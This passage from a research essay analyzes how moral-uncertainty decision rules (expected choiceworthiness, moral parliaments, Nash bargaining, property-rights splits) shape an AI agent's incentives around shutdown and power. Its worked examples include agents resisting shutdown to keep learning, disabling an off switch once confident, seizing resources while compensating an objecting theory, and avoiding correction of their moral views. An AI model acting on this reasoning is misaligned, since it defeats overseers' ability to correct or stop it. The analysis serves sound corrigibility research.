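Bostrom's trick matters more when there is no deal to make. In the earlier example with one theory for shutdown at credence 0.2 and ten for survival at 0.08 each, suppose that each theory values only its own favorite outcome. Under a real lottery, the agent survives with probability 0.8. Under Bostrom's version, the delegates for the ten survival theories have no reason to combine their votes, because they believe that each vote adds the same probability to whichever outcome it supports. Shutdown then wins with 20% of the vote, since each of the other outcomes gets only 8%.

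All of this assumes that the delegates can vote for any outcome. Newberry and Ord would rather use common sense to choose the motions than include every possible one. If shutdown were never among the motions chosen, the agent would survive in all six relabelings, however neutral the voting was.

### What happens if talks fail

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves replace the vote with the Nash product of the theories' gains over the disagreement point. Its logarithm is a sum that ranks the options in the same way:

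p₁ × log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ × log(u₂ − d₂) + …

This looks like MEC with each gain replaced by its logarithm. The logarithm grows slowly when a gain is large and falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so the rule favors options that give every theory something. It also needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying theory 1's values by ten adds the same amount to every option's score, leaving their ranking unchanged.

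The options include every lottery over the available outcomes. The formula applies only to those that leave no theory worse off than the disagreement point. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves see no fact of the matter about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, since the negotiation is only a metaphor. They consider three kinds of disagreement point:

- Each theory receives the value of its worst available option.
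- A lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the agent does what that theory likes best.
- The point is fixed independently of the theories, for example as doing nothing, or as whatever is best apart from morality.

In the compromise case, these have the following effects, with shutdown and b1 as two possible fixed defaults:

| Disagreement point | Value to theories 1 and 2 | Choice | Relabelings that lead to shutdown |
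| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each theory's worst outcome | 0, 0 | Shutdown | 2 of 6 |
| Lottery over favorites | 5.1, 4.9 | Shutdown | 2 of 6 |
| Shutdown | 6, 6 | Shutdown | 6 of 6 |
| b1 | 10, 0 | b1 | 0 of 6 |

Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the value a theory assigns to its worst outcome or to a lottery over the theories' favorite outcomes. The rule therefore passes the neutrality test with either one as the disagreement point.

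A bargaining rule fails the test if its disagreement point is a named default. If the default is shutdown and we relabel the outcomes so that shutdown is worth 10 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2, the disagreement point takes those values. Shutdown is then the best outcome on Theory 1, so no agreement can improve on it for that theory, and the agent shuts down. In the compromise case, no outcome or lottery is better than another outcome on both theories, so the agent ends up with whichever outcome we name as the default in all six relabelings.

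For an agent that is already running, "doing nothing" could mean either switching off or carrying on as before. Carrying on might also be the best option apart from morality, if the agent or its owner benefits from the agent's operation.

The worst-outcome point has a different weakness, which is that adding an option neither theory would choose can change what the agent does. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to the compromise case, worth −50 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. The disagreement point becomes −50 and 0. Theory 1 would now do much worse without an agreement, which weakens its bargaining position, and the agent chooses b2 instead of shutdown. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves suggest ignoring options that are worse than another option on some theory and better than it on none. The disagreement point then returns to 0 and 0, and the agent shuts down.

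When lotteries are available, Nash bargaining also responds to changes in credence more gradually than MEC does. If credence in theory 1 rises to 0.65, MEC switches from shutdown to b1, while Nash bargaining with the worst-outcome point selects a lottery with an 87.5% chance of shutdown and a 12.5% chance of b1.

Without lotteries, b1 and b2 each offer no gain on one of the theories, so the product of the gains is 0 for each option. The agent then shuts down even if shutdown is worth only 0.1 on both theories. With lotteries, it would choose b1 with probability 0.51 and b2 with probability 0.49, which is worth about 5 on each theory.

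### How much protection a default gives

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves don't calculate how strongly naming an outcome as the default favors it, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose that k theories rank three outcomes independently and at random, and that the agent keeps the default unless another outcome is better on every theory.

Each of the two alternatives beats the default on all k theories with probability 1/2^k. Adding these gives 2/2^k, but this counts the cases in which both alternatives succeed twice. Both succeed only if every theory ranks the default last, which has probability 1/3^k. The default therefore survives with probability

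1 − 2/2^k + 1/3^k

Lotteries weaken the default slightly, because a lottery over the two alternatives can beat it on every theory when neither alternative does so alone. If each theory's three values are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, the default survives with probability

1 − (1 + k/3)/2^k

To derive this, suppose that n theories rank the default second and the rest rank it last. Each of the n theories accepts a lottery only if its favorite is likely enough, so it sets either a lower or an upper limit on the chance of the first alternative. If a of them set lower limits, the probability that every lower limit is below every upper limit is a! × (n − a)!/n!. Multiplying this by the probability of each combination of n and a, then summing, gives the formula.

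The chance that the agent shuts down is then:

| Number of theories | Shutdown is the default | Shutdown is the default, with lotteries | b1 is the default | Neutral rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 58% | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 79% | 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 5 | 94% | 92% | 3% | 33% |

The b1 column leaves out lotteries. With five theories, the result depends almost entirely on which outcome we name as the default. Being the default protects shutdown and continued operation equally well.

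Real moral theories agree on many things, so their rankings of outcomes aren't independent. The more they agree, the more often all of them rank some alternative higher. The figures for five theories are therefore probably too high for a typical agent.

The protection also has a drawback: under a named default, every theory has a veto, which is equally strong whatever the theory's credence. If a theory with credence 0.001 ranks shutdown first, the agent shuts down even if every other theory considers this a disaster. Splitting a theory into versions with different rankings adds vetoes, though splitting it into identical copies changes nothing, because their exponents add (x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6).

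### Gaining resources first and dividing them later

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) bases its disagreement point on an analogy with markets. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it. It can spend this share as it likes or make contracts with the other theories, and Nash bargaining determines which contract they agree on. If no contract would benefit them, the agent splits its resources, so someone torn between funding deworming pills and local soup kitchens would give to both.

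However, a split can be wasteful. In another of their examples, a donor is evenly divided between a theory on which more births would be better and one on which fewer would be. If she gave half her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects would cancel out. Spending everything on bed nets against malaria would be better according to both theories, so the contract between them puts all the money there.

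When the options are indivisible, each theory instead gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the lottery over the theories' favorite options, which is neutral. In the compromise case, the theories agree on shutdown before anyone draws a ticket. If they can't agree on a definite option, the agent can either let the lottery decide or choose the option with the highest chance of winning. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer both versions because they disagree about whether randomizing is acceptable.

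Whether an agent shuts down can depend on whether we treat shutdown as a question about dividing resources or as an indivisible choice. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a theory that favors shutdown and 0.1 in a theory that favors funding a project. Dividing the budget between them presupposes that the agent keeps running, because even if the first theory's 90% can go unspent, the agent has to spend the other 10%. If the theories instead get lottery tickets in proportion to credence and the winning theory decides, the agent shuts down with probability 0.9, unless the theories make a deal.

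It also makes a larger budget better on every theory. If each theory values only its own projects and keeps its percentage, doubling the budget doubles the amount available for each theory's projects. This holds at any credences, even though the theories favor different projects. Gaining resources first and dividing them later is then better on every theory than dividing what the agent already has.

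Harry Lloyd gives a human example in *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2022), a working paper for the Happier Lives Institute. Kathleen is unsure between a moral theory that prioritizes global health and one that prioritizes climate change. Each theory owns part of her working life and part of her money. Suppose the second theory favors a career in climate research, but this would take up her whole working life, and the theory doesn't have enough to buy the other's share. The best option under both theories may then be for her to take a well-paid job in software and divide her earnings between the charities they favor.

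The same thing can happen in the compromise case. Suppose the agent can split its resources between the projects behind b1 and b2, and each project's value is proportional to what the agent spends on it. An even split is worth 5 on each theory, which is less than the 6 from shutdown. If the agent could first acquire 20% more resources, the split would be worth 6, and with any more than that, continuing to run would be better than shutdown on both theories, even though they still conflict completely over how to use the resources.

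This agreement depends on the later division being reliable, since otherwise one theory might end up with everything. The way the agent obtains the resources must also be acceptable under both theories.

### A theory that opposes domination

On some moral theories, it is objectionable for an agent to take resources or control from other people. In an invented example, an agent has 100 units of resources and can seize another 100. It has credence 0.45 in each of two theories that value only the resources available for their own aims. It has credence 0.1 in a third theory that also values resources for its own aims but treats the seizure as being as bad as losing c units.

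Suppose that if talks fail, the agent doesn't seize anything and the theories divide the 100 units by credence, which gives them 45, 45 and 10. Nash bargaining then leads to the following results:

| Cost c to theory 3 | Does the agent seize the resources? | Spending by theories 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | 90, 90, 20 |
| 40 | Yes | 72, 72, 56 |
| 80 | Yes | 54, 54, 92 |
| 120 | No | 45, 45, 10 |

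If c is less than 10, theory 3 would accept the seizure in return for its usual tenth of the larger budget. If c is between 10 and 100, the other theories have to give it more than a tenth. For example, when c is 40, the seizure brings in 100 units and theory 3 loses the equivalent of 40, which leaves a net gain of 60. The formula splits this gain in proportion to credence, so theory 3 gets 6 on top of its original 10 and the 40 in compensation. If c is above 100, theory 3 loses more than the agent gains, so no compensation is large enough and theory 3 blocks the deal.

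A theory that opposes domination can therefore obtain compensation without preventing the domination. When c is 80, the agent still takes the resources, but it spends nearly half of its new total on that theory's projects.

Theory 3 can block the seizure only because the agent refrains by default. Suppose instead that the agent seizes the resources unless the theories agree otherwise. Theories 1 and 2 then expect to spend 90 units each. Without the seizure there are only 100 units, so theory 3 can't compensate them for giving up the seizure, however large c is. The most it can do is give up its own 20 units in return for a chance, below one in five, that the agent won't seize the resources.

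Bostrom hopes that a theory with low credence can prevail on the issues it considers most important by giving up influence on others. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives an example in which an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 in a theory that permits it. The choice of meal matters little on the second theory, so it agrees to a salad, perhaps in return for more charity work later.

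Representatives of a theory opposed to domination could try a similar trade, giving up their votes on everything else if the agent promises not to seize control. This works best when the other representatives don't care much about the issue. But if power is useful for most purposes, they probably care about it a great deal and will want a lot in return. Plant also notes that when one representative has £1,000 to spend and the other has £1, the richer one may do better by ignoring the other than by compromising.

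### Objections to bargaining

In a 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively ranked their bargaining approach below at least one version of MEC. In the published paper, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they find the approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Nash bargaining is attractive partly because it resists fanaticism. In the earlier high-stakes example, a theory with credence 0.01 valued keeping power at 1000, and an MEC agent followed it. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves prove that when two theories disagree about two options, Nash bargaining with the worst-outcome disagreement point always gives a lottery with chances equal to the credences. A Nash bargaining agent would therefore keep power with probability 0.01 in that example, even if the 1000 were a million.

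This resistance can fail with other disagreement points. Suppose a breakdown in talks has value −2,000 according to the theory with credence 0.99 and 0 according to the high-stakes theory. By their condition for this kind of case, the agent then keeps power with certainty. A breakdown is so bad according to the more credible theory that the bargain settles on the option this theory ranks lower.

They also object to the kind of caution the rule produces. Nash bargaining treats a gamble as safe if its expected value is decent on every theory, even when each possible result is terrible on one of the theories. With equal credences and shutdown worth 5 on both theories, an agent using the worst-outcome point would be indifferent between shutting down and flipping a coin between b1 and b2. Someone who wants an agent to hedge is unlikely to consider these options equally cautious.

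Another objection is that the result depends on how we group decisions. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe Jenny, who has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which cares more about the donation, and common-sense morality, which cares more about the killing. If she bargains over the two choices separately, she flips a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, each theory gives way on the choice that matters less to it, so she lets the two people die and donates to reduce extinction risk. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves think any grouping is arbitrary unless it includes everything she will ever do.

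Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it is capable of deciding on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should consider them together, but she can't decide everything she will do for the rest of her life. How questions are grouped also matters for power-seeking, because the representative of a theory concerned mainly with shutdown has nothing to offer in exchange if shutdown is the only question being decided.

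Newberry and Ord acknowledge a similar dilemma for the parliament. If it makes decisions one at a time, its choices can be cyclic, and a sequence of its decisions can be worse on every theory than another sequence. If it considers all decisions at once, nobody can work out what it would decide. They add that there is no agreed theory of how a real parliament should work, so fully specifying the moral one may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

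Lloyd objects that bargaining can penalize risk-averse theories. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a cautious theory that favors health charities and 0.4 in a risk-neutral theory that favors climate charities. If the disagreement point is a lottery over the theories' favorite options, the cautious theory will accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. In Lloyd's example, it gets only half the money despite its credence of 0.6. Theories that oppose domination because of what might go wrong could lose influence for the same reason.

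Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this result for divisible resources by making the disagreement point a definite split, so that failed talks involve no risk. Lloyd uses the same split but replaces Nash bargaining with a method that relies only on how each theory ranks the possible agreements. For each agreement, the method finds the fraction of possible agreements that each theory ranks no higher. It then picks the agreement whose lowest fraction is highest. The method can therefore also include theories that don't rank gambles by expected value. If the disagreement point is neutral, so is the method, and an agent using it would still tend to keep its options open.

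## What changes if the agent expects to learn which theory is true?

An MEC agent that would otherwise accept shutdown may keep running if it expects to find out which theory is true. In the compromise case, it chose shutdown because it would have to pick between b1 and b2 while still unsure, which made survival worth only 5.1. If it will learn the true theory before picking, it will choose b1 if theory 1 is true and b2 if theory 2 is true. Survival is then worth 10 either way, compared with 6 for shutdown.

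The agent doesn't have to be sure of learning the answer. If it learns with probability q and otherwise keeps its present credences, survival is worth

10q + 5.1(1 − q) = 5.1 + 4.9q

which is more than 6 once q exceeds about 0.18. So a chance of less than one in five is enough to reverse the choice.

In general, an MEC agent that won't learn anything values a state at the highest average across theories that it can get from there. If the agent will learn the true theory before its next choice, it values the state at the average of the theories' separate maximums, which is never smaller than the highest average.

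### Counting the relabelings again

Learning also changes how many relabelings of the compromise case lead to shutdown. The six relabelings fall into three pairs, depending on which values shutdown receives:

| Shutdown's values on theories 1 and 2 | Average for shutdown | Survival without learning | Survival with full learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 10, 0 | 5.1 | 6 | 7.96 |
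| 0, 10 | 4.9 | 6 | 8.04 |

The agent now keeps running in all six relabelings instead of four. When it was choosing among three outcomes, neutral rules led to shutdown in exactly a third of the relabelings. Now it can also choose the plan "b1 if theory 1 is true, b2 if theory 2 is true", and no similar plan includes shutdown. If both theories assigned the same values to the outcomes, such a plan would be useless and the count would stay at four.

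The result is different if the agent can still shut down after learning. Staying on is then worth 10 in every row, because the agent can always reach the best outcome under the true theory. After learning, it shuts down if that outcome is shutdown, which has probability 0 in the first row, 0.51 in the second and 0.49 in the third. So the agent delays shutdown in every relabeling, but averaged over the three rows, it eventually shuts down a third of the time, as before.

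Expecting to learn can also outweigh a moral objection to resisting shutdown. Earlier, a penalty of two points on both theories was enough to make an MEC agent shut down in all six relabelings. With full learning, the same penalty reduces the value of survival to 8, 5.96 and 6.04 in the three rows, which is still more than shutdown is worth, so the agent resists in all six. Only a penalty of more than four points would make it shut down in every relabeling.

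### Why a learning agent values POWER

Turner and colleagues base POWER on average optimal value, the most value an agent could get from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. The distribution represents an observer's uncertainty, since the agent knows its own reward function.

The same calculation applies to an MEC agent that is unsure which reward function is morally correct but will find out when it reaches the state. If we replace the observer's distribution with the agent's credences, average optimal value becomes the expected choiceworthiness of being in that state. This is POWER, apart from the state's own reward and a change of scale. An agent that expects to learn therefore directly values power in the theorems' sense, even if none of its moral theories assigns any value to power.

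Suppose that in the eight-state environment with the two rooms, the agent's credences treat each state's reward as an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and its discount rate is 0.9. If it will never learn more, every state has an expected reward of 1/2, so being in any state is worth 5 and the agent has no reason to avoid shutdown. If it learns all the rewards on arrival, the shutdown state is still worth 5, but L1 is worth about 5.8 and R1 6.5, so the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

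Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent in a Markov decision process can replace uncertainty about its reward with the expected reward only if it can't learn more about the reward. We relied on this condition when we reduced MEC to a single utility function to use theorem A.13.

Learning also makes the theorems about POWER more useful. Relabeling the outcomes in every theory while keeping the credences fixed gives the orbit of a distribution over reward functions. So if the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, then in most relabelings of its profile the agent values the future from the first state at least as highly as the future from the second. This requires that the theories' rewards depend only on the state, that the theories share a discount rate, and that the agent learn which theory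 is true before it next acts.

### The value of free information

The compromise case is an example of a more general result, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. It had forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose an agent will learn exactly one of several possible findings E before choosing an option f. Good's inequality is

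Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

where p(E) is the probability of finding E, EU is expected utility, and each maximum is over the available options. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

This holds because an agent that learns first could still choose the option that is best now, whatever it finds, and get the same expected utility as choosing it immediately. The agent gains if at least one possible finding would make another option better.

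Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, lists the main conditions. The agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will conditionalize, which means adopting the probabilities it now assigns conditional on what it learns. Learning also must not change the agent's options or how much it values them. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents that update on uncertain evidence.

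*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. MacAskill and colleagues think everything in their book would also work with imprecise credences, but this argument suggests that the value of moral information may be an exception.

Agents that give extra weight to bad possibilities may also refuse free information, because it could mislead them. In the compromise case, this caution means the agent needs a higher chance of learning before it prefers survival to shutdown. If learning succeeds with probability q, survival yields 10 with probability 0.51 + 0.49q and 0 otherwise. If the agent multiplies the possible gain by the square of its probability, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, survival beats shutdown only when q is above 0.54, compared with 0.18 without risk aversion. If learning is certain, survival is worth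 10 on either theory, so there is no risk to avoid.

### How much moral evidence is worth

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral information, which they define as anything that should change one's credence in a fundamental moral claim. It can be an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of deciding with it minus that of deciding without it.

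In one of their examples, a foundation has $10 million to give away. It can fund bed nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or a campaign to free 380 million hens from cages. The foundation's leader has credence 0.01 that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, and credence 0.99 that it is worth nothing. The campaign's expected value is equivalent to 38,000 human years, so she should choose the nets. But if she learned that the hens matter, she could gain the equivalent of 3.7 million human years by switching to the campaign. She has a 1% chance of learning this, so learning the truth is worth 37,000 human years in expectation, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets.

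Evidence about morality is rarely conclusive, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the philosophical literature is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about 23,400 years (the book's figure is 23,263 because of intermediate rounding). At 75% it is worth about 3,000 years, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund the nets whatever answer she found.

In the compromise case, suppose a source of evidence will point to the true theory with probability r, whichever theory is true. If r is 0.51 or less, the source can't improve the agent's choice, and survival is still worth 5.1. Above that, the agent should follow the source, which makes survival worth 10r. The agent therefore keeps running if the source is right more than 60% of the time.

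The agent may also be willing to spend a long time learning. MacAskill and colleagues describe a student who is 95% sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% sure that they matter equally. She can either become a lawyer and support her family, or work for a charity and save lives abroad. They calculate that she should be willing to spend up to 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics if that would tell her for certain which view is right. The share is similar in the compromise case, where staying on is better than shutdown as long as study takes less than 40% of the agent's time, if b1 and b2 lose value in proportion to that time.

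### What if the favorite theory could change?

In the compromise case, an MFT agent that won't learn anything follows theory 1 and chooses b1, worth 10. If it will learn which theory is true, it may end up following theory 2 and choosing b2, which is worth 0 on theory 1. The definition of MFT doesn't specify what probability the agent should give that outcome when it decides whether to stay on.

On one reading, evaluating the future by theory 1 means supposing that theory 1 is true. Under that supposition, the agent will learn that theory 1 is true and choose b1. Survival is worth 10, so the agent stays on.

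On another reading, the agent uses its overall credences to predict its own later choices. It then expects to choose b1 with probability 0.51 and b2 with probability 0.49, so staying on is worth 5.1 on theory 1. Shutdown is worth 6, so the agent shuts down rather than risk having its favorite theory replaced. Under MEC, by contrast, the prospect of learning makes the agent stay on. If learning succeeds only with probability q, staying on is worth 10 − 4.9q on this reading, and the agent shuts down once q is above about 0.82.

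According to theory 1, survival would be worth 10 instead of 5.1 for this second kind of MFT agent if it learned nothing. The agent would therefore accept some loss to avoid evidence, even if gathering it took no effort or resources, and it might try to stop people from correcting its moral views.

The first reading seems more natural if the agent is learning which theory is true. Good evidence tends to point to the true theory, so if theory 1 is true, the agent should expect the evidence to favor it. The second reading fits a change in moral views that doesn't depend on which theory is true.

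An MEC agent has to draw the same distinction. Suppose its views will shift entirely to theory 1 with probability 0.51 or to theory 2 with probability 0.49, whichever theory is true. Survival is then worth 5.1 on theory 1 and 4.9 on theory 2. The average is about 5.0, slightly worse than if the agent kept its present credences, and it shuts down. It therefore stays on to learn only if it trusts that what it learns will be connected with the truth.

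Bargaining rules also give different results under the two readings. If each theory's representative uses the agent's overall credences, a future in which the agent learns the truth is worth 5.1 on theory 1 and 4.9 on theory 2, the same as the lottery over the theories' favorite outcomes. Both representatives would then rather agree on shutdown. If each representative assumes that its own theory is true, both value survival at 10 and neither wants shutdown.

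### Learning from the people who can shut it down

An agent that wants to learn from people has a reason to leave them in charge. Suppose the people in the compromise case know which theory is true, and the agent can propose b1 and let them approve it or shut the agent down. They approve if theory 1 is true, which gives 10, and shut the agent down if theory 2 is true, which gives 6. Deferring to them therefore has an expected value of 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 6 = 8.04. This is better than shutting down without asking, which is worth 6, or disabling the switch and choosing b1, which is worth 5.1.

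Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether some action would be good for her. It can take the action, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her decision. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot then benefits from the off switch by its own standards, since she presses it only when the action would be bad. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still describes the framework behind this game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a standard solution to the problem of getting agents to accept shutdown.

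The result depends heavily on the human being right. In Neth's example, an assistant, Rob, considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. But if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better not to ask. Rob would still gladly listen to her answer if it could then ignore it, so an agent can value information without being willing to defer.

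The agent in the compromise case tolerates many more mistakes because it is almost evenly split between the theories. If people make the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 8.04 − 4.98e, which is better than shutting down immediately as long as e is below about 0.41. If the agent's credence in theory 1 rises to 0.95, it does better by disabling the switch once e is above about 0.07. If it becomes certain of theory 1, any chance of a mistake makes disabling the switch better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their game, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has a reason to disable the switch unless she always decides correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Learning can therefore give an agent a reason to defer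 at first and then remove that reason as the agent becomes more confident.

People may make mistakes more often about moral questions than about hotels. The robot in the off-switch game wants to satisfy the human's preferences, which she presumably knows well. An agent trying to find the true moral theory can only treat people's decisions as evidence of which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues point out that every past generation committed serious wrongs because of false moral views, and they would be surprised if ours were the first to be broadly right. An agent that agreed with them might not trust people enough to let them decide.

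People can also decide badly because the agent knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works with either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version she has. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

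| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to approve only if she has the new system, which gives an average value of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which raises the average to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows. An agent that had learned everything people could teach it about morality would be in this position.

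Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a further limit that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. With another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide. Suppose the agent in the compromise case has to make its proposal now but would later learn the true theory from another source with probability q if it kept running. Disabling the switch is worth 5.1 + 4.9q, which is more than the 8.04 from deferring if q is above 0.6. The agent gains from disabling the switch because people can only approve b1 or shut it down, and can't tell it to pursue b2. If they could, and always chose correctly, deferring would be worth 10 and the agent would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

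## Does it matter whether the rule is applied to whole plans or at each step?

For some rules, this changes both the agent's choice and its power-seeking tendency. In the compromise case, an agent using proportional-chances voting never shuts down if the delegates vote once on complete plans and make no deals. If the delegates vote at each step and foresee the later vote, the agent always shuts down. An MEC agent makes the same choice either way.

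### Actions and outcomes

An agent in Montezuma's Revenge that assigns values directly to its first moves tends not to go down, even if every other move is fatal. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this agent with one that assigns values to what is on the screen after 1,000 steps and plans its moves accordingly.

Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the score, the items collected and the surroundings can all vary. If there were 50 times as many, an agent that maximizes the value of the final screen would leave the room for at least 50 times as many members of each orbit as it would stay for. The agent has to survive to leave, so it goes down first if that is the only safe first move.

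Only the second kind of retargeting is relevant to power, because power depends on which futures an agent can still reach, and we can't infer that from the number of available moves. The same distinction applies to random choice. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination.

In the compromise case, the agent first chooses between two actions, staying on and shutting down. Counting actions favors neither. Staying on has an advantage only because it can lead to two of the three outcomes.

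### The compromise case in two steps

Suppose the agent holds one proportional-chances vote on whether to stay on and, if it stays on, another on whether to bring about b1 or b2. In the second vote, theory 1's delegates support b1 and theory 2's support b2, so b1 wins with probability 0.51. If the delegates foresee this lottery, theory 1's delegates value staying on at 5.1 and theory 2's value it at 4.9. Both groups value shutdown at 6, so they all vote for it.

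In a single vote on whole plans, the delegates can't express this preference, because each votes for its favorite plan and shutdown is nobody's favorite. When we let the delegates make deals over whole plans, they gave shutdown at least 81% of the votes. When they vote in two steps, they reach shutdown without a deal.

The relabelings show that the tendency changes too. Each row of the table covers two of the six:

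| Shutdown's values | Values of the two survival outcomes | Chance of shutdown, voting on plans | Chance of shutdown, voting at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 6 | 10, 0 and 0, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 0 | 6, 6 and 0, 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0, 10 | 6, 6 and 10, 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the delegates vote on whole plans, the agent shuts down a third of the time on average, as under any neutral rule. When they vote at each step, shutdown is more likely in four of the six relabelings, and the average rises to two-thirds.

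The step-by-step rule treats the options in each vote alike, but it isn't neutral over final outcomes. The agent can settle on shutdown in the first vote, whereas b1 and b2 each depend on a second lottery. Shutdown has this advantage only because of the order of the decisions. If there were one way to keep running and two ways to shut down, with a later vote between those two, the same rule would favor keeping running.

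Voting at each step can also keep an agent running when voting on whole plans would shut it down. Take the earlier agent, with credence 0.2 in a theory that favors shutdown and 0.08 in each of ten theories that each value only one outcome, a different one for each theory, in which the agent survives. In a plurality vote on plans, shutdown wins with 0.2 against 0.08 for each alternative. Suppose instead that the first vote is only on whether to stay on. If a random draw settles the later tie, staying on gives each of the ten theories a one-in-ten chance of its favored outcome, so all ten vote for it. Staying on wins by 0.8 to 0.2.

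Repeated lotteries also favor actions the agent can't undo, whether that is shutdown or a seizure of power. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine that a theory with credence 0.001 favors pressing a "doomsday button", such as one that shuts down the internet forever. The theory has a 0.1% chance of success in a single lottery over whole plans, but about a 63% chance within 1,000 steps if there is a lottery at every step. The same arithmetic applies to a theory that always votes to switch the agent off.

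Ecoffet and Lehman consider holding a single lottery before deployment, but they doubt it would solve the problem. Many teams might deploy agents, each with its own lottery, and every later change in an agent's credences would seem to require another draw.

### Why MEC gives the same answer

At the second step, an MEC agent would choose b1, so at the first step it compares 5.1 for staying on with 6 for shutdown. It therefore shuts down, as it does when it compares whole plans.

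The two methods agree in all six relabelings. MEC reduces the profile to one utility function, so the agent wants the same thing at both steps as long as the credences and the exchange rate between theories stay fixed. The same is true of MFT as long as the favorite theory doesn't change, and in the compromise case MFT leads to b1 either way.

An agent can lose this consistency if it estimates the future incorrectly. Suppose a designer calculates the value of staying on separately for each theory, assuming that every later choice will follow that theory. The calculation then uses b1 for theory 1 and b2 for theory 2, so staying on has an estimated value of 10 under both. An agent that averages these estimates stays on, both here and in the other relabelings.

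The agent's estimates are the same as if it were going to learn the true theory before its next choice, but it learns nothing. In the original case, it stays on, expecting 10, but gets 5.1 on average.

### Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman met the same problem when they trained agents to act under moral uncertainty in 2020. They observe that philosophers usually describe a choice between possible worlds, while a reinforcement learning agent takes many small actions whose effects depend on what it does later. They therefore define the value of an action a in state s, according to theory i, as

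Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Wᵢ(first step) + γᵢ × Wᵢ(second step) + γᵢ² × Wᵢ(third step) + …]

where Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness of each step on theory i and γᵢ is that theory's discount rate. The expectation assumes that after a, the agent follows the policy it actually uses, which is a compromise among all the theories. In the compromise case, this makes the value of staying on depend on which outcome the agent would really choose.

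Nash voting is one of two tested ways of combining the theories at each step. Each theory has the same budget of votes for a whole episode and can spend it for or against any action. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Unlike in Nash bargaining, the theories learn how to vote by competing with one another.

In variance voting, theories can't vote strategically because their votes are their Q-values, rescaled by variance and weighted by credence. The variance is an average over the states the agent encounters, so a theory can still have more influence in a state where it has more at stake.

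The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. X varied from 1 to 10. In the simplest version, the agent can divert the trolley toward one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. The main results were:

| Environment | Nash voting | Variance voting |
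| --- | --- | --- |
| One switch | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | The agent diverts the trolley more often as X rises |
| A switch and a man to push | The agent almost never chooses the compromise | The agent often compromises when credences are close |
| A switch and a "doomsday" action | The extra action has no effect | The extra action often changes the choice, although neither theory wants it |

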